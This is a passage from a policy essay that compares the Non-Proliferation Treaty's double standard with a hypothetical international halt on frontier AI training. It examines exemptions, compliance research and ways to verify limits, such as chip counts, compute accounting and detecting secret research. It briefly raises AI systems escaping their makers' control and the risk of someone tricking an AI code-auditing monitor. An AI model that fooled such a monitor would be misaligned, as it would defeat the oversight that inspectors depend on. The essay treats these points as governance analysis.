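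The negotiators finished the test ban on time, but they had not agreed on a date for it to take effect, and 30 years later it still has not. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, including China, Russia and the United States. The Middle East zone had no date either and does not exist. Singh thought the extension had made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. At the least, the majority had given up its only scheduled chance to withhold consent.

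The critics had more success in court a year later. The General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court found that using them would generally be unlawful but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, and the president's casting vote decided it. They agreed unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament.

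Article VI does not contain those last words, so the judges strengthened the obligation. But the opinion was advisory, nobody had asked the court about disarmament, and the judges set no deadline. Singh reported that all the other nuclear-weapon states condemned the opinion.

At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states accepted 13 practical steps, the most specific promises they have yet made. The steps included an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and a commitment to preserve the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, as its terms allowed. The next review conference, in 2005, ended without any agreed decisions.

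### An exception for India

Until 2008, the main rule barred states outside the treaty from buying nuclear fuel or reactors unless they put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporting countries that set this rule, had formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test again, but it kept its weapons and the reactors it had set aside for military use.

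Supporters argued that the deal brought more of India's programme under inspection than isolation had, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not sold bomb technology abroad. Opponents replied that India now had one of the main rewards of treaty membership without joining. The United States also wanted India as a partner against China, so safety and self-interest both favoured the deal, just as both favour halting rivals in L's case.

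The form of India's exception helps to separate the two explanations. The suppliers exempted India by name, though they could have published general conditions, such as a clean export record and a halt to testing, and admitted any country that met them. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not receive it. Given its record, Pakistan might have failed a general test, but the suppliers never set one. India received its exception ten years after Singh's government had attacked a system with one rule for the powerful and another for everyone else.

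### The 2026 review conference

The parties also failed to agree on a final document in 2015, 2022 and 2026. In 2015 the United States blocked the document because of a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, an unkept promise from 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to make it acceptable to everyone, but decided not to put it to the parties. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli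 attacks on its nuclear facilities. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran was holding the other members hostage.

The disarmament section had become much weaker by then. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the final version lost or softened. The early draft stressed the urgency of disarmament, criticised the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. It also stated the principle that indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which directly answered Singh's complaint about 1995.

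Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, notes in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) that this was weaker than Article VI, which already obliges them to negotiate. The five would not restate that obligation in full, although it dates from 1968 and has no deadline.

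The majority kept a passage supporting the test ban despite American opposition. But consensus drafting also lets any determined state remove what it dislikes. Two other paragraphs, one on North Korea's weapons programme and one on safety at the occupied Ukrainian plant, were also dropped, apparently because Russia objected. Most non-nuclear states seem to have been willing to accept the weak version, so the argument over disarmament did not block the document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers not to rely on that patience, calling it "simply wrong" to assume that others will keep their side regardless (IPS, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, 2026).

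### Enforcement by force: Iran

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran are the nearest real case to what L threatens. Iran is a non-nuclear party to the treaty. Israel has never joined, and it has nuclear weapons that it does not acknowledge. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

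They had serious reasons. Iran had run a secret weapons programme in the past and had not explained nuclear material that inspectors found at undeclared sites. It had enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations use and most of the way to weapons grade. At the 2026 conference, the American delegate said that such levels had no civilian purpose and that Iran was refusing access to inspectors. The British delegate said that Iran had failed to cooperate fully for more than two decades. The treaty also has a gap, because it lets a state enrich uranium for peaceful use and so come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon. An enforcer that waits for proof of a bomb may therefore act too late.

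The objections are also serious. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said days after the first attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a weapon. The treaty does not authorise its members to bomb one another. Under general law, as the World Court summarised it in a 1996 opinion, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, or when the UN Security Council decides on military measures. The United States had also abandoned the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's enrichment. It did so in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement. Iran's delegate said that 168 students had died in their classrooms on the day the second war began. He also said that the United States, Britain and France were violating the treaty by refusing to give up their own arsenals.

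Both sides have a point. The board's finding isn't false just because the states that acted on it have nuclear weapons, but Iran's breach doesn't make their attacks lawful either. Still, the contrast between Iran and Israel is hard to defend as a rule, because Iran accepted inspection and broke some of its terms, while Israel never accepted inspection of its weapons programme and so had no such terms to break. The disputed sentence of 2026 was unequal in a similar way. Article II already forbids Iran, like Brazil and Japan, to acquire nuclear weapons while it remains a member. All three may leave on three months' notice, but the word "never", read literally, would have bound Iran alone permanently.

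The bombing also hurt safety, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 and the outside world then knew less about its uranium than it had before the first attacks. L would risk losing information in the same way if it disrupted a training run in R that inspectors were already watching.

### What to look for in an AI halt

L may promise T that it will work towards limits on its own laboratories and an agreed end to the halt. T should ask what will happen if L has done neither by a set date. Of the promises they made in 1995, the nuclear powers kept the one with a date and neglected the others. T and other third states should also avoid the non-nuclear majority's mistake of giving all its support at the start by extending the treaty indefinitely. For example, they could agree to block chip shipments to R for one year at a time, and renew only if L has met its commitments.

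T can apply Trivedi's method to the inspection rule by deleting the word "R" from it. If L says that its own laboratories could not work under the resulting rule, T learns that either the rule is stricter than L thinks reasonable or L does not intend to keep to the limit. L may have a good reason to hide some things, such as the design of its models, but it has less reason to hide the size of its training runs.

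Exceptions matter even when L applies the rule to its own laboratories. L might let an ally train a model above the limit, or ignore a run there that it would have disrupted in R. A country's friendship with L doesn't make its training run safer, so T should ask what conditions the ally met and whether R could meet them too. L may even offer T an exception as a reward for its support. If L cannot name a safety condition that T meets and R does not, the offer is evidence that L cares more about who has powerful AI than about whether anyone can control it.

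## Whether a double standard weakens compliance

An exemption can be unfair without weakening the halt in practice. If R would comply and T would help just as readily under an unequal rule as under an equal one, T could treat fairness as a point of principle and decide on other grounds. But critics of unequal rules usually claim that others comply less and help less when an enforcer exempts itself.

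A state can sign up to a rule, obey it, or help enforce it against others, and it can do one without the others. Iraq joined the NPT and ran a secret weapons programme. India built the bomb without joining, but its supporters say it did not sell the technology to anyone. A state can also keep its own promises but refuse to punish a neighbour that breaks them. In the worked case, R has to decide whether to obey. T has no frontier project to give up, so L is mainly asking it to help with enforcement by searching cargo, closing its data centres to R's companies and voting for sanctions. Most of the research is about signing up and obeying, so T can learn more from it about how R will behave than about how other third states will behave.

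### Fewer weapons programmes under an unequal treaty

The most direct question is whether states that joined the NPT became less likely to seek the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies of this question. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers often disagree about when a weapons programme began or ended because governments hide them. Few states have built a bomb, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result.

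A harder problem is that governments choose whether to join. A state with no interest in the bomb gives up nothing by signing. If most members were like that, the treaty would look effective even if it restrained nobody. Other states may have wanted the bomb but signed under pressure from allies, or signed under one government and regretted it under the next. The treaty could restrain these states, because a government that expelled the inspectors would reveal its plans. But outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, since every member has reason to claim it never wanted the bomb.

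*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year and a member 1.14%. The countries compared might still have differed in ways the study could not measure, such as a secret desire for them. According to CSIS, a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

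This is fairly good evidence that an unequal rule can work. It does not show that the inequality was harmless, because every member in the study had joined the same unequal treaty. To find out how much harm the exemption did, researchers would need to compare this treaty with a similar one that also bound the nuclear powers, and there has never been one.

States may have tolerated the exemption because the treaty's expected benefits do not depend on anyone inspecting the American arsenal. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, optimists believe that the treaty reduces each member's uncertainty about what the others are doing and makes the consequences of cheating worse. T would get a similar benefit from an AI halt only if it had reason to fear projects in states like itself.

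### Whether the size of the arsenals matters

A closer test of the double standard is whether changes in the nuclear powers' own behaviour have affected other states' behaviour. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, rejects the common view that the United States must first change its own arsenal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that security, economic and political factors drive other states' decisions. After accounting for these, he finds "little if any remaining variance" for American nuclear posture to explain. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had already written that there was little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of weapons.

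If they are right, R will decide whether to obey L based on its own interests, and smaller gestures of restraint by L will hardly matter. But changes in the American arsenal are a poor test of the exemption, because the United States has never given up its weapons. The arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but the treaty still exempted the same five states. Similarly, L might train somewhat smaller models that were still above the limit it enforced on R. If R ignored that gesture, T would not learn how R would respond if L stopped at the limit.

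Knopf compares the arguments on both sides in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* and instead expects signs of commitment to disarmament to increase other states' support for non-proliferation, though not to solve all of its problems. He groups the possible causes of this increase under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology.

In the worked case, the security cause would be R's fear of what L might do with the systems it goes on building. The institutional cause might be that third states lose confidence in the body that runs the halt, if they come to see it as an instrument of L. The normative cause might be that officials in T feel no duty to uphold a rule that L ignores. The domestic political cause could be that T's opposition attacks any minister who closes a port to please L. The psychological cause could be that R's leaders feel insulted enough to refuse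 a halt that would benefit them. L would need different remedies for these causes. For example, letting R's inspectors into its data centres might calm R's fears but not help a minister in T who is facing an election.

Knopf's policy brief on this research, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out two objections to his view. The first is that the United States and Russia have already made large cuts, with no noticeable rise in support for non-proliferation. The second is that if the United States disarmed, allies that rely on its weapons for protection might build their own. L could similarly argue that if it stopped training without being sure that R had stopped too, states that depend on L for protection might start their own projects. T should take this argument seriously if L has many such allies, but it supports checking R carefully as well as exempting L.

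A January 2026 Quincy Institute brief predicts that a three-way arms race among the nuclear superpowers would give "scores" of states that now forgo nuclear weapons a reason to acquire them. If that happens, it will support the view that strong states' own conduct affects whether others comply. But the brief attributes the effect to fear and the wish for a balance of power, which could lead a state to arm even if it had no complaint about fairness. The prediction also can't be checked yet.

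### Pressure, inducements and collusion

Another explanation, from Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), is that so many states accepted unequal terms because of decades of painstaking work by the American government. According to *Rebecca Davis Gibbons*, an NTI page introducing the book, the United States had many tools for persuading others to join or support non-proliferation agreements as the most powerful country of the nuclear age. Shaw's *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (2022) says the book fills a critical gap by explaining why states adhere to the regime.

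Political scientists have also modelled how superpowers get states to join a treaty. States that lose little by complying join on the treaty's terms alone. Those that lose more need individual deals with a superpower. If a state would lose so much that a deal is not worthwhile, it stays outside and the superpowers punish it. L could follow the same policy, offering T a trade agreement and threatening R with disruption. T should then remember that another third state may support the halt only because L offered it a deal, not because it thinks the halt is fair or even necessary.

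Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain from which all its members gained, and others as a cartel of the powerful. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, combines the two views in a mathematical model. In the model, most states comply voluntarily because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few would build the bomb anyway, and the superpowers cooperate to stop them, which they can do only if there are few states to coerce. Coe and Vaynman found support for the model in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

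In this account the superpowers were acting in their own interest. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' reviews, explain that both superpowers had found nuclear-armed allies hard to control. The two cooperated partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to keep either from exploiting the other. One reviewer, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other. Either way, two governments pursuing their own security produced a regime that many other states preferred to the alternative.

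In the model, a double standard could also do damage without driving many states to build weapons. If unfair terms made even a few willing states reluctant, the enforcers would have more states to coerce and might no longer have the means to do it.

Fair treatment among the states without the bomb may matter even more. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, stresses that a state gives up the bomb more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its peers from getting one. The United States did not always meet that expectation. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Other research in the same collection shows that Washington kept pressing Pakistan, Israel and South Africa to hide their weapons and not to test them, but Julia Macdonald suspects that it would have been tougher on them if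 they had been less useful.

American leverage may also be weakening. Bell (2023) argues that the sources of American influence over proliferation are declining, and that the United States will have to "pay more" for the agreements it can still get. An enforcer with less to offer or threaten needs more willing partners, so an exemption that did little to weaken compliance in 1970 may weaken it more today.

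The strongest version of the fairness argument has failed so far. *Is the NPT unraveling?* notes that when the treaty was new, it was widely believed that states without nuclear weapons would not go without them indefinitely while a few others kept theirs. Disarmament has made relatively little progress since then, yet only North Korea has left the treaty. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) compares non-proliferation to drought prevention because few people object to either goal. But resentful members can stay in a treaty and do little to enforce it, which would not show up in a count of withdrawals or weapons programmes.

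### Experiments on hypocrisy

Admiral Karl Dönitz escaped punishment at Nuremberg for Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare after his lawyer showed that the US Navy had used its submarines in a similar way in the Pacific. Answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own conduct is now called whataboutism, and R would probably use it against L.

Political scientists have tested how well it works on the American public. In August and September 2021, they had 2,452 adults read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, the government held refugees in overcrowded camps where guards were reportedly violent, and planned to deport them. The researchers chose Russia, Turkey or Germany at random as the foreign government. In each story, the United States condemned the foreign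 government and promised to punish it.

Some respondents then read that the foreign government had declined to comment or had denied the accusation. Others read that it had accused the United States of double standards, and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claims about American conduct. The table compares the double-standard accusations with declining to comment.

| American conduct that the foreign government cited | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
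|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | Down 18 percentage points | Down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | Down 7 points | No significant change |

The accusation was about as damaging from an adversary as from an ally. Approval fell by 21 points when it came from Russia and by 22 when it came from Germany, though the results for Turkey were less consistent. The researchers attributed nearly a third of the fall to lost credibility, as respondents came to doubt the United States' commitment to democracy or human rights, and only about 5% to a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. L should therefore not expect people's distrust of R to protect it from the charge. If L trains models above the limit while stopping R from doing so, R can cite conduct that is both similar and recent, the most damaging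 combination in the experiment.

In January 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 adults and added replies from the American government. None of the replies helped in the election story. In the refugee story, approval recovered by eight points when the government described its wider record of helping refugees, and by 11 when it said it had investigated the complaints and taken measures. L might win back some support in the same way, by admitting that its exemption is a problem and promising to end it. But respondents saw no proof of reform, so an insincere promise might work equally well, and T should therefore ask for the reform itself.

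Unlike the research on the treaty, these experiments assigned the replies at random, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the replies caused the differences. But they measured Americans' opinions of their own government just after the participants read a short invented story. The researchers leave open whether whataboutism also sways the public in third countries. The results are therefore much better evidence about whether L could keep its own citizens' support for a long halt than about whether T would help or R would obey.

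Unlike survey respondents, T's ministers would also have to consider trade with L, L's threats and what its intelligence services know about R. Even in the experiment, support for sanctions fell only slightly more than half as much as approval did. People can find an enforcer hypocritical and still want it to punish the offender, and governments probably can too.

### How far the nuclear evidence applies to AI

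The nuclear evidence suggests that many states will tolerate an unequal rule if they benefit from it and the enforcer has enough rewards and threats to bring in the rest. AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that make this less likely.

The Soviet Union helped the United States enforce the NPT, mostly against weaker states. L would have no such partner, because R is the state L wants to stop. L would have to carry the burden alone, against the country most able to resist. Maddux and Macdonald left open whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union had. A one-sided halt would almost rule out such cooperation, so L would need much more help from third states than the superpowers did. This gives T more bargaining power than a small state had in 1968, at least if several third states bargain together.

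R would also give up more than a state that renounces nuclear weapons. Such a state can still have nuclear power stations, although Iran's enrichment shows that civilian and military uses overlap. The uses of a large AI model are harder to separate, because the same model might write attack software, help to design medicines and run a company's accounts. R would therefore give up an unknown amount of economic growth along with the dangerous capabilities. This would make more states reluctant to comply, and L would have to buy or force their compliance.

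How much this matters depends on where L sets the limit. If the limit is far above today's models, R loses little at first and more as its laboratories approach it. If the limit is below the current frontier, as Scher and colleagues propose, R would lose something at once. T has no frontier project to lose, but it might lose R as a supplier and have to buy from L.

L has nothing to offer in return that compares to the nuclear umbrella, the American promise to deter attacks on allies such as Germany and Japan. Such a promise can work for decades without anyone having to carry it out. L could offer access to its own models to make up for lost growth, but it would have to provide that access every day, and it could raise the price or cut off access during a dispute. R would depend on a state that had just threatened its laboratories for part of its economy. T might find the offer more acceptable,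 but it should still ask for a fixed term and an agreed price, since the NPT's promise to share peaceful technology had no deadline and no inspection.

The most important difference is that the danger may come from L's own systems. The NPT's main purpose was to stop more states from getting the bomb, and it could do that while leaving five arsenals in place. A halt meant to stop humanity losing control of AI would not work that way, because a training run in L could cause the same catastrophe as one in R.

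Suppose L's project and R's each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19%. Stopping R alone reduces it to 10%, while stopping both removes the risk from these projects. The unequal halt still lowers the risk to T by nine percentage points, which may be well worth having. The risk to R falls by the same amount, but R must give up its own project and live with both L's dominance and a 10% chance that L's project destroys everyone. R is therefore much more likely than T to refuse.

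A shared danger might also make abstaining easier than it was with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can protect the state that has them, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz even argued that "more may be better" because he thought they made states more cautious. An AI system that its makers cannot control protects nobody. If R's leaders were convinced that their next training run would probably escape their control, they would have reason to cancel it whatever L did, and L's exemption would matter much less to them.

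But R's leaders would have to be close to certain of catastrophe. If they think the chance is 10%, they may prefer that risk to living under L's dominance, especially when L is already running the same risk. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. R's leaders could also take L's continued training as a sign that L does not believe its own warnings.

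L could persuade R more effectively by showing R's scientists the evidence and letting them repeat the tests than by having its officials describe the danger. L may have good reason to withhold details that would help R build the system. T could ask whether L has shared the rest, and whether R's scientists still think the next run is safe after seeing it.

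## Finding the exemptions and checking the enforcer's own programs

L can exempt itself from a halt without writing the exemption down. The limit might be set just above L's latest training run, take effect after its next one, or cover training but not research. Each of these rules would formally apply to every state but still favour L. T's officials therefore have to look for what the text leaves out, and then ask how anyone could check whether L was obeying the rest.

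### Reading the text

It helps to draw up two columns, one for L and one for R, and fill in both from the text. An exemption appears wherever the columns differ, or wherever they match but only L gains.

The officials can first check whom the rule binds. A rule for "commercial developers" would leave out a military laboratory. A rule for companies operating in L might leave out their subsidiaries abroad, some of which could be renting data centres in T.

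Then they can list the activities that the rule covers. Developers can improve a finished model by training it further (post-training), so a rule that counts only initial training lets L keep improving its best model indefinitely. The use of existing models matters too, because L's models might find security holes in R's computers or help to design their own successors. The rule may also leave out military and classified work by not mentioning it.

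Research on algorithms is easy to overlook, but it allows more capable models to be trained within the same compute limit. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If L's laboratories were free to do this research and R's were not, L could reach that level first without breaking the limit.

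The start date also needs checking. Suppose L's largest run so far used 5×10^26 FLOP and R's used 10^26, and L announces a halt that begins in six months. L could use the time to finish a run of 2×10^27 FLOP. R would hurry too, but if it lacked the chips for a larger run, L's largest run would go from five times the size of R's to 20 times before the halt began.

The last line of each column covers inspection. T needs to know who chooses the inspectors, whether they can visit a site that L has not declared, and whether L can turn them away. If nobody can check whether a state is meeting a duty, that state is nearly exempt from it, especially if it is hard to punish.

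### What four rules would do to the lead

The same invented figures show how much depends on the wording. L is ahead by a factor of five. Suppose each state would quadruple the size of its largest run every year if nothing stopped it. The table gives the training size of the largest model each could use after two years.

| Rule | L | R | L's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 8×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 | 5 times |
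| Cap of 10^26 on other states only | 8×10^27 | 10^26 | 80 times |
| Cap of 5×10^26 on everyone | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | None |
| No new runs above 10^24 for anyone, existing models stay | 5×10^26 | 10^26 | 5 times |
| No new runs above 10^24 for anyone, larger existing models withdrawn | 10^24 | 10^24 | None |

A cap on other states alone widens the lead enormously and leaves the danger from L's own models in place.

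A cap of 5×10^26 on everyone lets R catch up in a little over a year. This rule is the most generous to R, but it lets a second state train models of a size that only one has reached so far. It makes sense as a safety measure only if L can show that models of that size are safe. If the danger begins at 3×10^26, the rule allows R to train dangerous models.

Barring everyone from new runs above 10^24 treats the two states identically but preserves L's lead. Letting existing models stay can be innocent, since hospitals and companies may already depend on them. But L's lead could still grow during the halt if its models were good enough to help with research and R's were not. T should therefore check what the rule allows people to do with existing models.

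Withdrawing the larger models as well removes L's lead in models, but not in chips or know-how. If the halt collapsed and L had five times as many chips as R, L could rebuild its largest model in the time R took to rebuild its much smaller one. Withdrawal is also hard to verify. A trained model is a set of numbers that fits on a few disks, so L could hand over one copy and keep another.

The size of a training run is only a rough measure of a model's ability, because better data or methods can make up for a smaller run. But it is good enough to show whether a rule widens or narrows the enforcer's lead.

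### Auditing a real draft

Scher and colleagues published a proposal for a halt in November 2025 and attached a full treaty text, with 15 articles and commentary. No government has adopted the text, so it is not evidence of any state's intentions, but it is detailed enough for T's officials to practise on.

The draft binds every party, including the United States and China. Its chip controls and threat of disruption also apply to states that don't join. If T refused to sign, it would lose its supply of chips and still have to keep to the limit.

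The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP has no exception for the leader. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The United States and China could therefore each stop such a run in the other country or in T.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit, and they reason that nobody can recall those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are already public. They would instead limit post-training of old models to 10^23 FLOP. This makes the draft closest to the rule that freezes the lead. That seems at odds with their concession that the United States would give up its lead, but the two are consistent if "lead" means the ability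 to pull further ahead. American companies would keep their larger models for a while, but they could no longer use their advantage in chips to build better ones. The draft also restricts research on better chips and on general training methods, which are two of the ways a leader stays ahead.

The treaty still leaves room for several possible exemptions. Its technical body could authorise special cases, such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, and some of these could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. "Safety tests" is a broad phrase, and a laboratory might need to train a powerful model in order to test it. As with India's nuclear exception, T could ask for general conditions instead of special cases.

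The draft allows more automated checks and less in-person inspection at sensitive sites, because Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want foreigners in their data centres. It still requires proof that these sites are not doing forbidden work, which makes it stricter than the nuclear powers' voluntary safeguards. But Scher and colleagues admit that different treatment could damage the agreement if states saw it as unfair.

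A more serious gap is in the rules for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Any party could request one, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But every member of the governing council must approve the request, and the council starts with only the United States and China. Under the draft's wording, either of them could block an inspection of its own territory, while T could not.

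The draft is also weaker on the use of existing models than on training new ones. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but warned that controls on use would be harder to enforce if better models arrived before a treaty. Better models have since arrived, and METR's finding that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast suggests that an updated draft would need stronger rules on how existing models may be used.

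### Counting chips

Large training runs leave clearer physical traces than anything else T would want to check in L. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI depends on it and governments can track the hardware or build controls into it.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Inspectors would count the chips and could compare the total with manufacturers' records. Such checks are feasible because few companies are involved in making advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

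Suppose the records show that L received 5 million chips and inspectors find 4.6 million. If the missing 400,000 were as fast as an H100 and ran at half their top speed, they could repeat L's largest training run in about a month. L would have to explain where they went. The comparison depends on accurate records, so T should prefer records from a factory abroad to records from a company that answers to L's government.

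Inspectors would also have to look for unrecorded chips. Scher and colleagues believe that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that anything below 100 might be very difficult to find.

Hidden chips matter more under a strict limit than a loose one. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 of them would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks but would need more than 30 years to reach 5×10^26. The strict rules in the table, which stop L as well as R, are therefore the easiest for L to break in secret. T may have to choose between a limit low enough to be safe and one it can be confident L is obeying.

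### Watching what the chips do

Counting chips shows where they are, but not what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator logs all the work done there. Inspectors check parts of the log, for example by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

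A data centre in L with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 560,000 of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule one out. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole data centre for nearly four months, and inspectors could hardly miss it.

Limiting the connections between chips may be simpler. Chips training a model together must exchange much more data than chips answering users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. L could still sell its existing models to the public, but could not efficiently train a large new one there. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. L would then have less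 reason to turn them away to protect commercial secrets.

Other methods are weaker. Inspectors probably can't rely on power use alone to tell what a chip is doing if its owner wants to mislead them. A chip could also report its location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but anyone who extracted its secret digital key could fake the location.

Most of these tools were not ready in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart expected the majority to need years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, was somewhat more optimistic, and judged that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre for confidential checks. Until then, inspectors and cameras can do some of the checking, and L could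 accept them immediately. If L says that checking must wait for better technology, T can ask why L won't let inspectors count the chips in the meantime.

The Oxford report is more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, where it expects severe political barriers. L will almost certainly refuse to let foreigners examine its drones, but the halt doesn't depend on those inspections because nobody trains frontier models on drones. T can accept an exemption for weapons that run AI and still refuse one for large training runs that L's army pays for.

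### Secret research

Confidence is lowest for research, because it may need very few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to detect or deter forbidden work on algorithms, from resident auditors to sting operations, and warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

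Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones. A secret laboratory in L could therefore collect promising ideas through small experiments, but proving them at full scale would carry a greater risk of discovery. L might instead store the ideas and test them when the halt ended, which would turn a hidden lead into a real one within months.

Inspectors could station auditors full time at the laboratories that L has declared, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every power station since 1978. They could also have an AI system read the laboratories' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But Scher points out that someone would have to check that the system reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

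To find undeclared work, T would depend heavily on what it could learn from and about researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice where they work. If several hundred leading researchers in L left for jobs they could not discuss, that would be a warning, though they might be working on something permitted. Interviews are less useful if L chooses who attends or sits in on them, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct.

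Whistleblowers could reveal a project that satellites would miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. T could also offer asylum on its own, though sheltering someone who had exposed L's classified work would take courage. A lack of whistleblowers is only weak evidence that L is complying, particularly when informants face prison.

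Scher guesses informally that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The estimate applies better to companies and academics than to governments, because L would not prosecute scientists it had ordered to do the work.

AI systems may soon do much of the research. This would help a state hide its work, because AI systems are easy to copy and small ones can run on ordinary computers. Inspectors would have one advantage, which is that intrusively monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

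T can therefore hold L to a promise about large training runs much more firmly than to a promise about research. If L says it has stopped both, T should give less weight to the claim about research, even if T has no reason to suspect L.

### Giving the other side a hold

Inspection can reveal a breach, but it doesn't provide a way to punish one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI's future, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tries to solve this problem. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, though the group puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at only 5–20%.

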